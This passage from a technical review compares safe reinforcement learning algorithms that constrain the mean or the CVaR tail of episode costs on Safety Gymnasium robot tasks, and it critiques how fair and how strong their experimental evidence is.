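The result also assumes that a few episodes don't dominate the squared cost, which can happen even when every episode has a cost. Suppose that 98% of episodes cost 1 and 2% cost 1,000. Almost all of the average squared cost then comes from the 2%. The relative variance of that average is 49/N, the same as the lower bound for a CVaR gradient at α = 0.98. Canary's estimates are therefore most useful when costs vary moderately, as battery use does, and least useful when most episodes have low costs and a few have catastrophic ones.

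As the tail shrinks, noise unavoidably grows in estimates of the CVaR gradient, but not always in estimates of CVaR itself. Tangri and Calliess point out that if costs have a maximum, CVaR can become easier to estimate because all the tail costs approach that maximum.

### How the baselines were chosen and tuned

This comparison uses a modified version of the CPPO algorithm that Ying and colleagues published. The original sets a floor on the return, and that floor changes with the policy. Tangri and Calliess replaced the floor with a fixed limit on the CVaR of the cost, which suits the comparison better, and added a term that raises λ in proportion to the current violation.

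CPPO was also the only algorithm they tuned, trying at least 12 settings per task and rerunning the best candidates with 30 seeds. On EcoAnt, they varied the strength of the added term from 60 to 2,400. The lowest violation rate was still about twice the permitted rate, and the reward collapsed at the largest values. On IcyLake, all 12 settings had violation rates of 32% to 37%, even when λ reached its cap.

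The small tail may help explain the IcyLake result. If 35 episodes in 100 exceed the limit and ν is at the VaR, the CVaR penalty applies to only the worst two. The other 33 violations are not penalized, so the policy gets little training signal for avoiding them. But CVaR-CPO reduced its violation rate to 2% on the same task, so this problem with the constraint can be overcome.

Tangri and Calliess designed Canary, so they had an interest in its success, although the extra tuning favoured CPPO. The cost limits may have favoured Canary, because they picked limits that some policy could meet under Canary's constraint, which is stricter than the CVaR constraint. Tighter limits may rule out every policy under Canary's constraint but still allow some under the CVaR constraint.

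The table also shows how often episodes exceeded the limit, but not by how much. CVaR methods penalise severe violations more than mild ones, so the table leaves out part of what they are meant to achieve. No algorithm had only a mean-cost constraint, so the results can't show whether a tail constraint was necessary.

### PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-CVaR

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, used PPO to train policies under tail and mean constraints. Their algorithm, SIM, sorts episodes into good and bad and trains the policy to imitate the good and avoid the bad. To test SIM with a CVaR constraint, they wrote a CVaR version of PPO and compared both algorithms with WCSAC and with PPO-Lagrangian, which constrains the mean cost.

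They set α to 0.5 and used the Gaussian formula. An episode counts as good if its return is high enough and

Z + 0.8σ ≤ β,

where σ is the standard deviation of the collected episodes' costs. Hoang and colleagues report that PPO-CVaR performed better than PPO-Lagrangian in both of the environments they tried, with lower costs. SIM earned still more reward at the same expected cost, while WCSAC struggled.

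The experiment measured only average cost, so it doesn't show whether PPO-CVaR had a smaller tail. A lower mean would be expected anyway. If PPO-CVaR uses the same Gaussian formula, it requires the mean plus 0.8 standard deviations to be at most β. With β = 18, the limit in the main tests, and a standard deviation of 10, the mean could be at most 10. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 10 would have been a better comparison, because it would show whether the CVaR constraint does anything that a stricter mean limit doesn't.

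If PPO-CVaR also earned more reward, the gain must come from more successful training, as with CPPO's lead over PPO.

Other CVaR experiments have similar gaps. Jiang and colleagues compared their version of SAC with WCSAC on a highway-merging task. Their version had slightly higher reward and lower mean cost over five runs, but they didn't test an algorithm with a mean-cost constraint on that task or report tail costs in the main comparison. Lee and colleagues compared their CVaR-constrained PPO only with unconstrained PPO. The evidence is better for SAC, because Yang and colleagues and McCarthy and colleagues measured tail costs for both SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC.

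### Seven algorithms with a measured CVaR

In 2026, Hou and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison by training seven algorithms on the same tasks. Three used a mean-cost constraint: PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS, which uses simpler gradient steps than CPO. Three others targeted the tail: a PPO variant that gives extra weight to high-cost episodes, PPO with a quantile cost critic, and WCSAC. The seventh, their own BCPPO, adds a penalty to a mean-cost constraint. They trained each algorithm for a million steps with five seeds on three navigation tasks and two walking-robot tasks.

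No other algorithm had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is a weak result, because it holds automatically for any algorithm with the highest return or the lowest CVaR. The result is stronger on Push1, a task in which a robot pushes an object, because BCPPO did at least as well as each of the other six algorithms on both measures. Three of those six target the tail, while BCPPO uses a mean-cost constraint with an added penalty.

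The costs used in the experiments make these results hard to apply to real hazards. Hou and colleagues replaced the tasks' own safety costs with a small cost for motor effort and an occasional spike when the length of the robot's observation vector exceeds 15. That threshold has a different physical meaning in each task. They also divided each episode's cost by its number of steps, so a long episode with many spikes can have the same cost as a short one with few. They estimated each policy's CVaR from only 20 test episodes. The mean-cost baselines came from a maintained software library, but the team implemented the three tail methods itself, so differences in implementation may also have affected the results.

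### How often mean-constrained policies exceed the limit

Chemingui and colleagues compared CPO under its usual mean-cost constraint with four methods meant to keep individual episodes within the limit. None of the four uses a CVaR constraint. EVO models the largest costs with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events. Saute and Simmer add the remaining budget to the state, and Simmer also varies the budget during training. SteinGate, the team's own method, compares recent costs with a safe reference distribution.

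All five algorithms trained for 10 million steps with six seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, and the average return of those episodes:

| Algorithm | PointGoal within limit | Return | CarGoal within limit | Return | PointCircle within limit | Return | CarCircle within limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
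| CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 | 25.7% | 22.86 | 77.5% | 47.16 | 57.8% | 18.24 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 | 99.7% | 3.23 | 99.0% | 44.27 | 99.5% | 15.64 |
| Saute | 56.3% | 14.26 | 57.5% | 17.54 | 99.2% | 41.25 | 99.8% | 14.31 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.33 | 69.8% | 15.62 | 91.5% | 40.80 | 97.7% | 14.51 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 | 99.8% | 12.65 | 99.2% | 46.15 | 99.7% | 16.77 |

CPO exceeded the limit in about three-quarters of its episodes on the two goal tasks, partly because it had trouble keeping even its average cost within the limit, especially on CarGoal. But a perfectly enforced mean limit of 25 would still allow half the episodes to exceed 25 if costs were spread evenly around the mean. A lower mean limit might have kept far more episodes below 25, but the main comparison doesn't include one. In the table, an episode with a cost of 26 also counts as the same kind of failure as one with a cost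 of 200.

The loss of return varied widely between tasks. On the circle tasks, SteinGate kept over 99% of episodes within the limit, and its return was only 2% and 8% below CPO's. On the goal tasks, its return was 49% and 45% below CPO's, and EVO's was more than 80% below. Tetteh and Fleming examined this difference by measuring the tails of mean-constrained policies and asking when those tails can shrink without lowering return.

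## When the worst episodes can be made safe without losing the task

Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 test episodes and averaged the ten highest costs to estimate the CVaR at α = 0.9. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is at most 25, the usual limit for mean cost in Safety Gymnasium. Several methods produced tail-safe policies for running robots, but none did for robots that navigate among hazards. The study can't determine whether the navigation tasks or the training caused this failure, but results from other teams suggest that the training was at least partly responsible.

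### Safety Gymnasium's tasks and cost limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the suite of the same name as a successor to Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box, and it incurs a cost at each step it spends inside a hazard area or touching certain obstacles. According to *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), PointGoal1 has eight circular hazards in an area three metres square, and PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten fragile vases in an area four metres square. The button tasks also have moving obstacles.

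In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running forwards and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. *ProSh* (2025) gives this limit as half the maximum speed the robot reaches in training.

Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows a violation on 2.5% of the steps in a full-length episode. Without a constraint, Ji and colleagues' PPO policies had mean costs of 48 on PointGoal1, 151 on PointButton1 and between 543 and 944 on the four velocity tasks that Tetteh and Fleming later used.

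Meeting even the mean-cost limit is much harder in some navigation tasks than in the velocity tasks. On PointButton1, only one of Ji and colleagues' eight constrained algorithms met the limit, and its return was −0.1, compared with 26.1 for PPO. In the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower.

### Five mean-cost methods on three navigation tasks

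Tetteh and Fleming first measured the tails of five algorithms that constrain only mean cost:

| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR / limit | Return | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
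| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |

TRPO-Lagrangian is the Lagrangian method with trust-region steps that Achiam and colleagues compared with CPO.

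Every tail cost in the table is far above the limit, and only CPO's mean cost is within it. In the other eight rows, the algorithms failed to enforce the mean-cost constraint, so those rows are not evidence that the constraint is too weak. CPO's policies were safe on average despite a dangerous tail, but they also barely performed the task.

Longer training might have changed these results. Tetteh and Fleming trained for at most a million steps. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page from OmniSafe, the software library that supplied some of their baselines, gives results after ten million steps. On PointGoal1, CPO had a return of 20.5 with a mean cost of 29, and TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 18.5 with a mean cost of 23. The page doesn't report tails.

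### Four kinds of stronger constraint

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to shrink the tail with four families of methods. They did 38 training runs with one seed each, 29 on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1.

1. In 13 runs, a critic predicted whether the robot could still avoid a violation. The policy maximised return where the critic considered this possible and minimised the predicted violation elsewhere.
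2. In four runs, the state included the share of the cost budget left, and a penalty replaced the reward once the budget ran out.
3. In 12 runs, the costs of the last ten training episodes determined λ, through either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
4. In nine runs, a critic predicted 32 quantiles of future cost, and the policy's penalty was the average of the highest ones. The CVaR of recent episodes set λ.

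All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, runs from the last two families had returns near zero and CVaRs between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier, only settings with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that any penalty on cost also discourages the task. That could explain the lost return, but not the large cost tails that remained. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that starts outside them and stands still has a return of about zero and no cost. Policies with the same return and a CVaR of 130 are much worse than standing still. The algorithms therefore missed an available safe policy, which suggests that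 learning failed.

The λ updates may have contributed. With ten episodes and a 10% tail, the estimated CVaR is the cost of the worst episode, so it can jump whenever one bad episode enters or leaves the list. The test procedure may also matter because it used each policy's average action, without the randomness of training, which could leave a robot that moves hesitantly stuck inside a hazard for hundreds of steps.

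### OQ-SAC

Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), is a variant of ORAC, the off-policy method that explores optimistically. It trains three reward critics and three cost critics, each of which predicts 16 quantiles of future cost. The policy minimises

entropy term − average predicted reward + λ × average predicted CVaR,

where the CVaR is the mean of the four highest quantiles, so the penalty covers the worst 25% of predicted outcomes. Like ORAC, it shifts its actions optimistically when it collects data. A quarter of each batch for the critics comes from the costliest 10% of stored steps.

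Unlike ORAC, OQ-SAC keeps λ fixed, at 20 to 30 in the velocity tasks, where returns are in the thousands, and at 0.06 to 0.15 in navigation. The limit of 25 therefore doesn't appear in the policy's objective, and OQ-SAC is a penalty method whose safety depends on someone choosing a suitable λ for each task. Tetteh and Fleming fixed λ after an adaptive λ led to a final return of −628 in a run on the Ant task.

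They compared OQ-SAC with two mean-cost methods on eight tasks, with three seeds for each result except OQ-SAC on Walker2d, which had five:

| Task | OQ-SAC return | CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
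| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. In Walker2d it was tail-safe on four of five seeds, and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on every seed in Ant and Walker2d, although it constrains only the mean. No method was tail-safe on any navigation task.

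The CVaR penalty doesn't explain OQ-SAC's success. A variant whose policy penalty averaged all 16 quantiles, and so penalized mean cost, was also tail-safe on every seed in the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. In HalfCheetah, its return was 2,948 with twice as much training as the full method. In Hopper, its return was 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method, but with three seeds this difference is less than one standard error. A variant that kept the CVaR penalty but dropped the optimistic shift was also safe on every seed.

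They also ran the Gaussian version of WCSAC on the velocity tasks:

| Task | WCSAC return | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 |

WCSAC was tail-safe on every seed in HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return in Ant was negative, so it didn't learn that task. The comparison isn't a fair test of WCSAC's constraint because WCSAC normally adjusts λ, whereas here λ was fixed at 5 in every task, a quarter to a sixth of the values OQ-SAC used.

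### Is a lower limit on mean cost enough?

If a penalty on the mean can produce a safe tail, a user might not need a tail constraint at all. Markov's inequality gives this view some support. When costs are never negative, every episode that costs 100 or more adds at least 100 to the total, so

P(Z ≥ 100) ≤ E[Z] / 100.

A mean cost of at most 2 therefore guarantees that at most 2% of episodes have a cost of 100 or more. This bound is slightly stricter than the chance constraint Tangri and Calliess set for PointGoal when they compared Canary with other methods.

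A similar bound holds for CVaR. The total cost of the worst 10% of episodes can't exceed the total cost of all episodes, so the CVaR at α = 0.9 is at most ten times the mean. A policy with a mean cost of at most 2.5 therefore has a CVaR of at most 25. In general, limiting the mean to (1 − α)β enforces the CVaR limit β. The algorithm then doesn't need ν, a quantile critic or a tail estimate, and Paternain and colleagues' zero-duality-gap result applies.

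OQ-SAC's mean costs in the four velocity tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4. When the mean is this low, the tail stays within the limit whatever the shape of the cost distribution, which is why the mean-cost variant could do as well.

Tetteh and Fleming tested the idea by training SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with mean-cost limits of 25, 10 and 5, using one seed. In Hopper, a limit of 5 gave tail-safe policies with returns of 1,000 for SAC-Lagrangian and 1,319 for PPO-Lagrangian, both higher than OQ-SAC's average. In HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe with a limit of 10, but its return of 1,693 was about 40% below OQ-SAC's. PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe there at any of the three limits.

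PPO-Lagrangian's failure in HalfCheetah may also be due to short training. Its mean cost in the main comparison was 548, against a limit of 25. With the same limit, OmniSafe reports a mean cost of 3.4 and a return of 2,946 after ten million steps. That mean keeps the CVaR below 35, so the tail would be close to safe even at that bound.

A low mean limit has the drawback of ruling out policies with steady, moderate costs. A policy with a cost of 20 in every episode meets a CVaR limit of 25 but has eight times the permitted mean of 2.5. This matters little if a robot can avoid cost almost entirely, as in the velocity tasks, but a lot if some cost is part of normal operation. In Tangri and Calliess's EcoAnt task, where every movement has a cost, Markov's inequality would require a mean of at most 3 to keep 98% of episodes below the limit of 150. That would probably leave the robot almost motionless.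 CVaR and Canary's constraint both allow much higher costs there if the costs are predictable.

A policy that meets a low cost limit can also be hard to learn. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that as the limit approaches zero, Lagrangian methods often either break the constraint or stop completing the task, and attributes this to inaccurate critics. The paper's algorithm, also called SafeDreamer, learns a model of the environment. Before each action, one version uses this model to simulate many action sequences, discards those whose predicted cost is too high, and favours the remaining ones with the highest predicted return. If too few sequences look safe, it favours those with the lowest predicted cost. SafeDreamer achieved nearly zero cost on various Safety Gymnasium tasks, even though it constrains only expected cost.

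Tetteh and Fleming didn't test the alternative of lower mean limits in the navigation tasks, where every other method failed.

### Safe episodes with high returns

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. They ran one OQ-SAC policy per task for 200 episodes. Every episode in HalfCheetah and 99.5% of those in Walker2d had a cost of 25 or less. The median return of these safe episodes was above 2,900 in both tasks. In PointGoal2, the safe episodes had returns near zero. In PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

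This is a useful description, but much of it follows from the definition of tail safety. If more than 10% of episodes cost over 25, the worst 10% all do, so their average cost is also over 25. At least 90% of a tail-safe policy's episodes must therefore be safe. If the policy's mean return is also high, most of that return must come from the safe episodes, unless the few unsafe ones have extremely high returns. The proposal doesn't specify in advance which tasks allow such policies. Tetteh and Fleming describe it as an association that is neither necessary nor sufficient for control.

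They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, training OQ-SAC with one seed and λ = 0.06 each time:

| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Return in safe episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

Apart from the failed run with two hazards, the tail grew with the number of hazards. None of the policies was tail-safe, so the test doesn't show at what point control breaks down. The policy trained with one hazard is the most informative, because nine in ten of its episodes were safe, with full returns, yet the tail still exceeded the limit by 64%. A larger λ might have kept the robot further from a single hazard with little loss of return, but the test used only one value.

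The difference between the two groups of tasks may have a simpler explanation. In the velocity tasks, cost depends only on the robot's own speed. A robot that runs just below the limit keeps nearly half of the unconstrained reward and has no cost, whatever else happens in the episode. In navigation, the layout changes every time and the robot has to steer around hazards it senses along the way. The tail was controlled in every velocity task and no navigation task, so the results can't separate the effect of the cost distribution's shape from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

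The evidence for the successes is also limited. Each CVaR estimate uses ten episodes, and most results use three seeds. Suppose a policy had a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. Its CVaR would be 100, four times the limit, but there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 test episodes had that cost. With three such policies, the chance of this happening for all three is about 5%.

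### Evidence that navigation tails can be controlled

McCarthy and colleagues got much closer to a safe tail in PointGoal1. With α = 0.75, ORAC's worst 25% of episodes just met the limit of 10, with little loss of reward. The episodes had 400 steps instead of 1,000, but the task was not necessarily easier to make safe. The limit allows violations on 2.5% of steps, the same share as in the standard task. McCarthy and colleagues also lengthened the simulation's time step, following two earlier papers. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) takes a factor of 2.5 from those papers, and with that factor a 400-step episode covers the same simulated time as a standard one.

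Their measure is less strict than Tetteh and Fleming's because it covers a larger share of episodes. But the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes can be at most 2.5 times that of the worst 25%, so ORAC's average over the worst 10% was at most 2.5 times the limit. The lowest figure among the five mean-cost methods on PointGoal1 was 4.4 times the limit. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps and let λ adapt. The longer time steps also mean fewer decisions per episode, which may have made learning easier.

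A robot can also limit the tail of its cost distribution by stopping. In PointGoal1, it could collect goals until its cost budget was almost gone, then move to a safe spot and stay there. OmniSafe includes results for "early terminated" versions of PPO and TRPO. On PointGoal2, PointButton1 and CarButton1, the TRPO version had a cost of exactly 25.00 with no variation, as expected if each episode ended when the budget ran out. Its returns were 8.6, 9.5 and 4.3, in the same range as those of Tetteh and Fleming's policies whose tails were about ten times the limit or more. Stopping works only if the robot can do it without causing further harm, which is harder when obstacles move.
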